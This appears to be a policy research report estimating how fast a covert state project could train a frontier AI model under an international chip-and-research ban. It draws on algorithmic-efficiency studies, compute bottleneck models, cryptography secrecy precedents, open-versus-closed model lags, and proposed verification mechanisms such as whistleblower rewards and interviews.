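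Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, estimates how much this matters, using figures from an earlier version of the paper. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold for a developer whose runs grew with the frontier, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Holding compute fixed halves the exponential growth rate, from about 3.5× a year to 1.9×. Even at fixed compute, most of the gain came from the transformer.

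Forethought concludes that a hard limit on training runs would last longer than MIRI's rate of 3× a year suggests, and that this weakens the case for banning research. The opposite holds for plans that restrict research but let training runs keep growing, because larger runs would get more out of known methods and make new scale-dependent methods easier to notice.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Patel and Han measured efficiency gains directly at fixed compute. They trained small models with published recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10^19 FLOP per run, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With recipe and data updated together, the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 1.57 a year, a halving time of 18 months. Patel and Han warn that their runs may be too small to show gains that appear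 only at scale. They also left out synthetic data and post-training, so 1.57× a year is a low estimate of what a well-equipped project could achieve.

### Methods that need large runs

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already proposed distinguishing compute-independent methods, which help at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which bring large gains in large runs but help little or even hurt in small ones. They estimated from published results that two compute-dependent methods, the transformer and mixture of experts, gave gains of 20× to 50× and 7× to 11× respectively. Two compute-independent methods, layer normalisation and rotary position encoding, gave about 1.7× each. Josephson, a member of the team, guesses in a guest essay for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), that compute-dependent methods account for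 perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

They tested several methods on two small versions of GPT-2. A gain below 1 means that the method wasted compute.

| Method | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (each token uses only some of the earlier ones) | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model runs) | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
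| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| The last two plus FlashAttention (a faster way to run attention on a chip) | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The experiments only partly support the idea of compute-dependent methods. Sparse and multi-query attention stopped doing harm as the model grew, but neither saved any compute, so the evidence for large gains at scale comes from the literature. The supposedly compute-independent methods also depended on scale, but in the other direction, with their combined gain falling by about half when the model roughly doubled in size. Sanderson and colleagues stopped every run after 50,000 steps, well before the models had finished learning, which may have affected the comparison.

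Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found the same kind of decline in a more careful study. They tuned ten optimisers equally well and compared them at four model sizes. The best newer ones, a family that includes Muon, trained models 1.4 times as fast as the standard AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. The gains from better data may also shrink as models grow. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on bad text. A small covert run would therefore miss some gains that a large run gets, but it would benefit more from others.

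DeepSeek-V3 is Sanderson and colleagues' main example of how better methods can make up for restricted hardware. Its final training run took 2.79 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for export to China. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours on H100s and performed no better. This elevenfold difference is only a rough guide to the efficiency gain, because the two models used different chips and different data, and DeepSeek's low-precision arithmetic shortened the run without reducing the number of operations. Sanderson and colleagues consider 7×, from a controlled comparison by Google researchers, a more reliable estimate of the gain from mixture of experts.

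Josephson points out that the most important methods in DeepSeek-V3 work best at scale. The model is therefore a worrying precedent for an agreement that might fail to detect 1,000 chips, but less so for one that might fail to detect 16. DeepSeek's training run would take 116 days on 1,000 of the same chips and 20 years on 16 of them. The model's 671 billion parameters alone, at two bytes each, would also not fit in the memory of 16 H100s.

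### The effect on a covert project

A covert run would be small only compared with today's largest runs. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, a project that waits for better algorithms before starting would train for 10.9 months. In that time, 16 H100s could perform 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, and 1,000 could perform 1.4 × 10^25. Both are well above the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP at which Gundlach and colleagues found an efficiency gain of 3,360×. The very slow progress they report at 10^16 FLOP therefore has little bearing on a serious violator.

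How much compute a project saves also depends on the capability it is aiming for. Suppose that after the agreement is signed, someone invents an architecture whose gain over current transformers grows with compute as quickly as the transformer's gain over the LSTM. If it saves 30× on a capability that used to take 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it would save only about 5× on one that used to take 10^24 FLOP. A project with few chips still gets the full 30× if it is aiming for the more demanding capability, because *f* depends on how much compute the capability used to take, not on the size of the cluster.

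Later inventions would then save less compute. After the first one, the demanding capability takes 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If a second architecture had the same *f* relative to the first, it would save only 12× at this lower level. Together, the two would cut the requirement by about 350×, compared with 900× if the gain were constant. When gains are smaller at smaller scales, the requirement falls more slowly as it approaches what a hidden cluster can supply.

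This protection does not apply to an open breakout, in which a government can seize a large declared facility and immediately train at full scale, including with methods that looked useless in small legal runs. Tests under a training cap could therefore underestimate how much compute a method would save in a breakout.

### Objections to the evidence

In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho takes scale dependence seriously but objects to how far Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate. In the version Ho discussed, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for LSTMs, while the conclusions extended to 10^23. The latest version extends its conclusions only to 1.3 × 10^22, which is still about five orders of magnitude beyond those LSTM runs. Scale dependence may itself change over that range.

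Small errors in the exponents also matter. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Over eleven years that is 1.8× to 2.6× a year, so the yearly rate is much less uncertain than the total. A larger risk is that researchers haven't spent years learning how to scale LSTMs, as they have with transformers, and a better-tuned LSTM might perform closer to a transformer.

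Gundlach and colleagues may underestimate the gain from mixture of experts, which would shift the result in the opposite direction. They assume a constant gain of 2×, but Forethought cites two estimates that rise with compute, one of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and another of 20× at 10^20 FLOP. A comment on a LessWrong post about the research, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, derives 3× to 6× from another paper, depending on what fraction of the network is active. If these higher figures are right, scale-dependent methods account for even more of past progress.

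The most serious objection is that the experiments cover only part of what makes models better, leaving out better data and all post-training. Forethought thinks reasoning training probably depends on scale, because a model has to solve some problems by itself before training can reward it for doing so, and small models stop improving much sooner. But no one has measured how the gain changes with compute.

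Scale dependence also fits poorly with the evidence from 2025. Training compute grew little that year, so gains that come from scaling up old inventions should have slowed, but models still improved.

Data on large models do not show clearly whether algorithmic progress depends on scale. Ho and colleagues grouped models by training compute, in 19 narrow bands from about 10^23 to 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and measured how fast capability rose within each band. The rates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. If progress depended strongly on scale, capability should have risen faster in the higher bands, but there is no clear pattern. The lowest band had the fastest rate, and the two highest, with three models each, came next at 1.2. Ho and colleagues say they have too little data to measure this dependence.

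### How far to lower the rate

The case for a discount is strongest for rates that researchers estimated by fitting pre-training results over years of growing compute, such as the 3× a year from the 2024 study. The evidence supports at most about a halving of the exponential rate, which means taking the square root of the yearly factor, so 3× becomes 1.7×. That is close to Forethought's 1.9× at fixed compute and the 1.57× from the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment, although all three results concern runs or methods from before the recent growth of post-training.

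There is much less reason to lower the catch-up rates of 16× to 60× a year that Scher found for MIRI. The later models on Scher's trend lines used less compute than the earlier ones, so growth in training runs cannot directly explain the fall. Those rates have other problems, such as distillation and differences between companies, which an analyst should correct for separately.

When a rate combines pre-training and post-training gains, the discount applies only to the pre-training part. If each part contributes 3× a year, as in the rough calculation that gave 9×, halving the pre-training part on a log scale lowers the combined rate to 5.2× a year. The table applies these adjustments to 1,000 hidden H100s and a target of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, again without *P*.

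| Starting rate | Adjustment | Adjusted rate | Halving time | Earliest finish, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year, pre-training only | Halve the exponential rate | 1.7× | 15 months | 4.1 years → 7.0 years |
| 9× a year, including post-training | Halve the pre-training part | 5.2× | 5.0 months | 2.4 years → 3.0 years |
| 16× a year, catch-up | None | 16× | 3.0 months | 2.0 years |

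Analysts should use the 7.0-year figure as a slow case, not as the main estimate, because it assumes no progress in post-training. They should keep the undiscounted rate as the fast case, since an agreement that relies on a discount will fail early if the discount is wrong. Byrnes's estimate of 1.3× a year already excludes the transformer, so they should not lower it again.

Removing the transformer from the historical record altogether, because a covert project already has it, would assume that nobody will invent another architecture as important during the agreement. The record contains only one such invention in about a decade, which is too few to estimate how often they occur. Removing it would also make later progress look negligible at small scale, where the four post-2017 changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested together saved only 1.33×.

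## Estimating how fast research continues under the agreement

The measured rates of algorithmic progress come from years in which thousands of people worked openly on better methods and had more chips every year. Under an agreement, a chip cap would limit the compute available for experiments, and a research ban would reduce the number of people who run them. To estimate the rate that remains, an analyst needs to know how much past progress depended on compute and how much on the number of researchers.

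### How much compute past innovations took

One way to estimate how fast research would continue is to look at how much compute earlier discoveries required. Peter Barnett of MIRI did this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* for 36 pre-training innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute of every model trained for the paper that introduced it, and recorded the total speed of the chips used. The transformer, for example, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips.

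Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible amount of compute. Most of these nine perform the same mathematical operations more efficiently, so their inventors only had to check that the new code ran faster, without training a full model. In one case, though, this check took computing capacity equivalent to about 480 H100s. Among the other 27, the compute used per innovation grew 2.53× a year (95% interval 1.86× to 3.38×). Cheaper chips explain only part of that growth, because computing power per dollar rose about 1.3× a year.

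Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under a compute cap. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, around 10^21 FLOP, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s. Barnett therefore expects little slowdown from compute caps alone and thinks they probably need to be combined with legal restrictions.

The MIRI draft's training caps would have prevented even less. None of the 36 innovations took as much as 10^24 FLOP, and 24 took less than 10^22, which the draft leaves unrestricted. All the published experiments together used about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, half of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3. With 16-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, 1,000 hidden H100s could repeat them all in five weeks, while 16 would need about six years. A chip cap therefore slows research a lot if inspectors can enforce it down to 16 chips, but very little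 if they miss clusters of 1,000.

The figure of one half is also an average over about ten years, and recent innovations took more compute. All eight from 2024 used more than 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP, so a cap at GPT-2's level would have ruled out all of them. Their median was 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take sixteen H100s six months or 1,000 H100s less than three days. Barnett found no hardware figures for these eight, so the result for eight H100s describes research up to 2023. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, though the FLOP figure leaves out innovations that need almost no compute. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress.

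### What the catalogue leaves out

Published papers rarely report the compute used in failed experiments. They also leave out the later work that showed an innovation still helped in large models. The catalogue covers neither post-training nor the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barnett therefore treats the totals as a lower bound on the compute that researchers used. Researchers could have needed less than these totals, because people with few chips would run smaller tests, abandon weak ideas sooner and choose problems that take less compute.

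By a rough calculation, the missing experiments could greatly increase the total compute. In one forecast, Whitfill and colleagues assume that final training takes only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute, which leaves nine times as much for experiments. If the same ratio held for DeepSeek-V3, its experiments would have taken about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, 18 times the total for Barnett's catalogue. Running them would take more than a century on 16 H100s and 1.7 years on 1,000.

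The catalogue also counts every innovation equally, however much compute it saves. The transformer brought the largest known gain, but sixteen H100s could repeat its original experiments in under an hour and a half. Chinchilla scaling was the other change that mattered most in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, and the experiments behind it would take the same chips five months. Nobody knows whether the next large gain will take as little compute to find as the transformer did.

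### Progress that depends on growing compute

Whitfill and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that experiments are what limits progress. In their model, the efficiency of the best methods, *A*, improves according to

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ,

where *E* is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ is the benefit of running more of them, and β reflects how quickly new ideas become harder to find. As long as *E* grows exponentially, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. If experiment compute grows half as fast, efficiency eventually grows half as fast too.

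Under a chip cap *E* might stop growing altogether. Methods would still improve in this model, but ever more slowly. Solving the equation with *E* fixed gives a total gain after *t* years of

(1 + β*rt*)^(1/β),

where *r* is the initial rate on a natural-log scale. Suppose efficiency is improving 10× a year when the cap takes effect, so *r* is 2.3, and that β is 0.5. The first tenfold gain then takes 1.9 years and the second takes another 5.9. If β is 1, the two together take 43 years, compared with two years at the old pace. Both values of β are illustrations, because the paper gives only the ratio λ/β, which it puts at about 0.95 for OpenAI. The slowdown comes purely from freezing the supply of chips. Taking chips away would add to it.

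Whitfill and colleagues assume this bottleneck rather than test it. Compute and time horizons have both grown exponentially since 2019, but OpenAI's staff has also grown about 1.6× a year, so it is unclear from the trends alone which input mattered. In a version of the model where researchers also contribute to progress, halving the growth of compute slowed the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The 45% includes the direct effect of having less compute for training, so the slowdown in efficiency alone would be smaller.

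People who train large models give some support to the idea that compute is a bottleneck. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an interview with Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer of Google to show that many ideas work in small experiments but scale poorly. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A team without enough chips for large tests cannot tell these ideas from the ones that scale well. AI companies also use a large part of their compute for experiments, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes. They would have little reason to do so if good researchers could make progress without it.

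### Whether researchers can make up for missing chips

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, the scarce input limits output, and at zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. Most work on this question asks whether many automated researchers could speed up AI development without more chips. An agreement raises the reverse case, in which researchers remain but lose their chips.

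*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, so Whitfill and Wu measured how far the companies shifted their research towards compute in response. They found an elasticity of 2.58, which means that compute and researchers are good substitutes. But the largest models were also growing, so an experiment close to their size took more and more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw compute, the elasticity fell to about zero.

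Whitfill and Wu do not say which estimate is right, and the data are too weak to settle it, with only 27 observations, one per company per year. They had no data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. They admit that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because a fixed ratio keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Three months later, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker put research compute at nine times training compute, which is 27 times the assumed ratio. A different ratio would not matter if it stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did. The first estimate is also fragile, since pricing compute differently in one robustness check lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make the inputs weak complements.

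Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that skilled labour can replace a good deal of compute. Researchers can run smaller experiments, design them better and stop failing ones early. They can also work on data, or on the software that lets a model use tools, where large experiments matter less. Each efficiency gain then reduces the compute that later experiments need. Davidson's best evidence is that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past decade, even though training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips and the number of possible near-frontier experiments therefore fell. Progress should have slowed if those experiments were essential.

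Davidson still thinks a bottleneck is likely at some point, and the note's preferred range corresponds to an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* similarly expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck, but thought better experimental design and choice of projects could get far more out of a limited supply.

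The table shows what the dispute means for an agreement if researchers keep working but have only 1% of their former compute. It weights labour and compute equally, as Davidson does, and assumes that efficiency's exponential growth rate is proportional to the pace of research.

| Elasticity | Research pace | A rate of 10× a year becomes | Time for a 100-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu, raw compute) | 35% | 2.3× | 5.6 years |
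| 1 (top of Davidson's range) | 10% | 1.26× | 20 years |
| 0.83 (bottom of Davidson's range) | 6% | 1.15× | 33 years |
| 0 (Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments) | 1% | 1.02× | 200 years |

These figures are illustrative, since the table applies the elasticities to a hundredfold cut, and Davidson warns that economists usually estimate them from data in which the ratio of the inputs varies only about twofold. Even so, all four cases show a substantial slowdown, including the one in which researchers easily replace compute. This is compatible with Barnett's finding that half of past innovations needed few chips, because a project with few chips could still make a discovery but take much longer to reach it.

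The last row probably overstates the difficulty for a covert project. Whether an experiment counts as near-frontier depends on the size of the planned training run, and a project with few chips plans a smaller run. A test at 1% of the final run's scale takes 1% of its time. If efficiency improves 3× a year, the best length for the final run is 10.9 months, so the test takes 3.3 days on all the project's chips, whether it has 16 or 1,000. In the earlier example, the project with 1,000 hidden H100s waited 3.2 years before starting its run, which is enough time for about 350 such tests.

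### How far a ban would reduce research

*The Closing Window*, also by Barnett, concludes that because chip limits leave so much research possible, governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Scher offers the only available guess at how much a ban would reduce research. If frontier AI research became a crime, perhaps with prison sentences, Scher expects total effort to fall to 1–10% of its former level, because most people and companies obey the law, the work would carry a stigma, and investors would withdraw. Scher calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the ban.

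Estimating how much a cut in effort slows research requires another assumption. The simplest is that the exponential rate falls in proportion to effort. At 10% effort, a rate of 10× a year becomes 10^0.1, or 1.26× a year, and a 100-fold gain takes 20 years instead of two. But the rate may fall less than this, because the remaining researchers would duplicate less of each other's work and could concentrate on the most promising ideas. If the rate instead follows the square root of effort, 10% effort leaves 32% of the rate, and the same gain takes 6.3 years. Gan assumes a square-root relationship between research compute and the pace of progress, but did not estimate it.

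The next table applies both assumptions to 1,000 hidden H100s and a target that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP at signing. It leaves out *P*, and all the rows are illustrative.

| Remaining effort | The rate follows | Efficiency gain per year | Time for a 100-fold gain | Earliest finish after signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | 10× | 2 years | 2.3 years |
| 10% | Square root of effort | 2.1× | 6.3 years | 5.7 years |
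| 10% | Effort | 1.26× | 20 years | 13 years |
| 1% | Square root of effort | 1.26× | 20 years | 13 years |
| 1% | Effort | 1.02× | 200 years | 31.7 years |

A slower rate also makes the best training run longer, which would give the other parties more time to find it. The run lasts five months at 10× a year, 16 months at 2.1×, and more than four years at 1.26×. In the last row, progress is so slow that the project gains nothing by waiting and starts on the first day.

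The slowdown could be larger than either assumption implies. Researchers build on each other's results, and a ban would cut them off from most of those results and most of their colleagues. Each person who continued might then achieve less than before, in which case the pace of research would fall by more than effort does.

Scher's guess also fits a government's covert project less well than it fits other violators, because it describes the total research effort of everyone in the world, and a criminal law would deter most of them but not a government. Scher puts the number of people who matter for frontier research at thousands or tens of thousands, so 1% to 10% of a field of 10,000 would be 100 to 1,000 people. A determined state might assemble a team of that size, though *The Closing Window* points out that it could be hard to recruit top researchers secretly. For such a project, the analyst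 should estimate the size of the team directly and ask what share of the world's former research it could do. AI systems able to do research would weaken the ban further, since copies running on whatever hidden chips the project has could replace the missing researchers.

### Published ideas that nobody has scaled up

A ban stops new research but does not remove papers that people have already read, and many of the ideas in them have never been tested in a large model. Barnett's catalogue shows that useful ideas can take years to be adopted. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses a chip-programming technique from a 2014 paper, and its low-precision training draws on work from 2022. On the day of signing, a covert project would start with a stock of similar ideas, some of which would work.

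Scher suggests that companies could keep their unpublished methods secret, which might leave outsiders several months behind the frontier. Secrecy would slow a covert project at first but not stop it later. Such secrets are also often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect.

Nobody has measured how much compute the unused ideas could save. An analyst can treat them as a one-time cut in *C*, as with distillation. Suppose they are worth a factor of 10, equivalent to one year's progress at the old rate. The 1,000 hidden H100s would then finish in 3.2 years instead of 13 at 1.26× a year, and in 2.5 years instead of 5.7 at 2.1× a year. The amount the unused ideas could save therefore affects the result more than the choice between the two assumptions about effort. These times are somewhat too short, because the project would first have to use some of its chips to test which ideas work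 at scale.

### Research that stays legal

If an agreement limits chips but leaves research legal, a covert project can rely on what everyone else publishes instead of making its own discoveries. The relevant rate of progress is therefore that of the whole field under the chip cap. Barnett's catalogue suggests that this rate would at first stay close to the measured one. The model by Whitfill and colleagues suggests that it would then decline each year while the chip supply stayed fixed. The full measured rate is the safer assumption for the first year or two, and estimates over longer periods can use the declining rate as their slow case.

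Some proposals deliberately keep research open. In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China slow AI development together while their stock of chips continues to grow. Companies publish their training code and algorithms so that regulators and outside researchers can check them, and safety rules slow the pace of new methods. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that covert projects could use 38% of all capability progress under full openness, but only 7% if companies and governments guarded the algorithms closely. The plan keeps research open despite the greater access it gives covert projects, partly because they are expected to have few chips. One contributor's median estimate is that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's AI compute.

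## Judging whether new efficiency gains can be hidden

Inspectors can account for published methods fairly easily, because they can read the same papers as a covert team, work out how far the compute requirement has fallen, and shorten their estimate of breakout time. Their estimate will be too long if the team has a more efficient method that they don't know about. A laboratory may have kept the method secret since before the agreement, the covert team may have found it afterwards, or researchers doing permitted work may have found it and not declared it.

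### What a hidden gain leaves to be seen

| Origin of the method | People | Experiments and chips | Records | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory secret from before signing | Known staff of a known company | Finished, and legal at the time | Old code, notes and logs | Better than its declared compute explains, if inspectors can test one |
| Covert research after signing | A hidden team, perhaps including known researchers | Undeclared chips, busy for months or years | At an unknown site | Hidden along with the project |
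| Undeclared finding in permitted work | Declared staff | Declared chips, running permitted jobs | Code and logs that inspectors can request | Better than its declared compute explains, if the method goes into a declared model |

A laboratory can keep an old efficiency gain secret without further work, because the experiments behind it are over. Those experiments also broke no rule when the laboratory ran them. Inspectors do at least know which companies to ask about old gains. They don't know where to look for a covert team seeking new ones, but such a team gives them more to find, because it needs people, chips and electricity for as long as its research lasts.

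Inspectors already watch the people and chips that produce findings in permitted work. The MIRI draft allows for exceptions in fields such as medicine and self-driving vehicles, and a better training method from one of those fields would look much like ordinary engineering. Even the person who found it might not realise at first that it matters.

Inspectors cannot search for the idea behind an efficiency gain. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis describes how, while working at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, he wondered whether two people could exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key, which every expert thought impossible. The question came to him in bed one night, and he proved in a few minutes that it could be done, so an inspector searching GCHQ's offices the next morning would have found no trace of the discovery.

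Unlike Ellis's proof, most AI methods require their inventors to train models to find out whether the methods work. Inspectors have some chance of noticing those experiments and the people who run them.

### How long cryptographers kept their discoveries

Ellis had proved only that such encryption was possible. A colleague, Clifford Cocks, found a practical method in 1973, and another, Malcolm Williamson, found two more over the next few years. GCHQ shared the work with its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), but did not officially disclose it until 1997. In 1976 the American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman publicly proposed the same idea under the name public-key cryptography, and a year later three others described essentially Cocks's method, now called RSA. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the British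 work.

Around 1974, IBM engineers designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that became a US national standard. They already knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful attack that compares how a cipher treats pairs of slightly different messages, and they built DES to resist it. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explains that IBM kept its reasons for the design secret after talks with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers.

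| Discovery | Known in secret by | Others published it | Holder disclosed it | Time until rediscovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | 1976 | 1997 | about 6 years |
| RSA method | November 1973 | April 1977 | 1997 | 3.4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1988 to 1990 | 1994 | 14 to 16 years |

GCHQ hid its role in inventing public-key encryption for 27 years, but the method itself stayed secret for only about six. A breakout estimate depends on the shorter period, because once anyone publishes a method, inspectors can lower *C* to match, even if they never learn that the other party had it first.

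DES also shows that a finished product can reveal little of the knowledge used to design it. IBM and the government published the whole cipher, and outsiders soon suspected that its unexplained design choices concealed something. Many guessed that it was a deliberate weakness, but the choices were meant to strengthen the cipher. Researchers later recovered several of the design rules by reverse engineering, but the attack that those rules guarded against did not become public for over a decade. Inspectors who test an unexpectedly good AI model could likewise know that something is odd about it without knowing what.

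Secrecy also had a drawback for the people who kept it. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that the British never thought of digital signatures, one of the most useful applications of their discovery, and did not see it as a way to manage keys. The criticism about keys seems too harsh, since Ellis says the work began with the burden of distributing them to the armed forces. But Ellis concedes that GCHQ failed to anticipate one major class of public-key schemes. A small closed team may hold a method for years without getting its full value.

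These cases probably overstate how long an AI method would stay secret in an open field. Few people outside government worked on cryptography in 1970, whereas thousands now look for better ways to train models. But the cases could also understate it, because historians can count only the secrets that someone eventually disclosed. Schneier noted that when GCHQ made its announcement, outsiders didn't know whether the NSA had found public-key cryptography independently before learning of the British work.

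### How quickly rivals matched o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 and hid the model's reasoning steps from users. Within eleven weeks the Chinese company DeepSeek had a preview of its own reasoning model. *Reasoning Revealed* reports that, by DeepSeek's account, this model beat o1-preview on three of six reasoning tests, including a mathematics competition on which it scored 52.5% to o1-preview's 44.6%. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the technique about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

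Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found a longer lag using a stricter comparison. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, they ran open and closed models on a shared set of benchmarks for each period. By their measure, open models took 8.5 months to close the gap that o1 had created. For the agentic models that followed a year later, the lag was 4.8 to 6 months.

It is less clear how DeepSeek caught up. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, told an interviewer that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but he gave no details (Fortune, 2025). DeepSeek denied it. Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that nobody could rule out distillation completely, but that other laboratories had since tried to replicate the recipe and their results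 suggested that reinforcement learning alone was probably enough. If so, DeepSeek mostly rediscovered the method, and OpenAI failed to protect it by keeping it secret, even though no one had leaked it.

Rediscovery was easier because OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the first. Methods also spread between companies through gossip and researchers changing jobs. A covert project would announce nothing, and its staff would not leave for a competitor. A research ban would also leave far fewer honest researchers who might find the same method by accident. **A method discovered in secret during an agreement could therefore stay unknown for years**, as the cryptographers' methods did, even though commercial rivals usually catch up within months.

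Commercial lags are a better guide to what laboratories might be hiding on the day of signing. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in August, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A separate Epoch AI comparison found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

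A lead of *m* months in methods is worth a factor of *g*^(*m*/12) in compute, where *g* is the yearly efficiency gain:

| Lead at signing | At 3× a year | At 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4× | 2.2× |
| 7 months | 1.9× | 3.8× |
| 14 months | 3.6× | 15× |

These factors are rough. They assume the whole lag comes from better methods, but the leaders also have more chips, which makes the factors too high. Followers can also distil the leaders' models, which hides part of the leaders' advantage. The lags also start from a model's release. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. OpenAI therefore had GPT-4's methods for at least seven months before any rival could react to the product.

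### Scher's study of research verification

In June 2026 Scher asked how governments could verify a ban on AI research, using the MIRI draft as an example, and considered three kinds of violator. A state might run a secret project with its own hidden data centre and skilled security staff. A known AI company might continue restricted work while otherwise obeying the law. Academics or small groups might carry on for ideological reasons, but would probably make slow progress unless they found a new approach.

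Scher judges experiments on about eight H100s to be "effectively undetectable", because no known mechanism could reliably find every cluster of that size. About half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed no more than eight H100s. The larger tests that show whether an idea scales are easier to notice. A covert team must therefore either trust methods it has tested only at small scale or use enough chips to risk discovery.

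Estimates of how many people inspectors would have to watch vary widely. Scher and colleagues get a few thousand by counting the technical staff of the leading companies, and tens of millions by counting all software engineers and chip-company employees. They consider tens of thousands reasonable. The notes to *Article IX*, the draft treaty's article on verifying research, cite a much smaller number: David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget to develop a frontier model. Inspectors could plausibly keep track of 150 people, but a team that only needs to improve a known recipe could do without most of them.

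Scher collected 28 mechanisms that might help, and ranked them informally within four groups.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants |
| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, registration of research plans |
| Checking the use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training for new methods, monitoring of what people ask models to do |
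| Non-proliferation | 3 | Keeping algorithms, data and research-capable models from spreading |

Five of the 28, such as teaching researchers the rules, do not verify anything in the usual sense. Only the first group is meant to find a hidden project, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

### Finding people who know about a covert project

Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways to find a covert project. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers a model for rewards. It pays people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the sanctions it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer asylum to informants and their families.

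Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the value of such a programme depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Suppose that each member of a covert team has a 1% chance per year of informing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them informs within a year is then about 10% for a team of 10, 63% for a team of 100, and practically 100% for a team of 1,000. The 1% is invented, and the real figure could be lower because a government would choose people for their loyalty and watch them closely. But the risk of exposure still grows with the size of the team, so methods that a few people can develop and use are easier to hide.

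Inspectors could also interview researchers, just as inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can interview chemical plant staff. Interviews can expose hidden research if people contradict each other or lie badly. Polygraphs add little, since scientists have not shown that they are reliable for screening. But Scher thinks even a weak signal could help inspectors decide where to look further.

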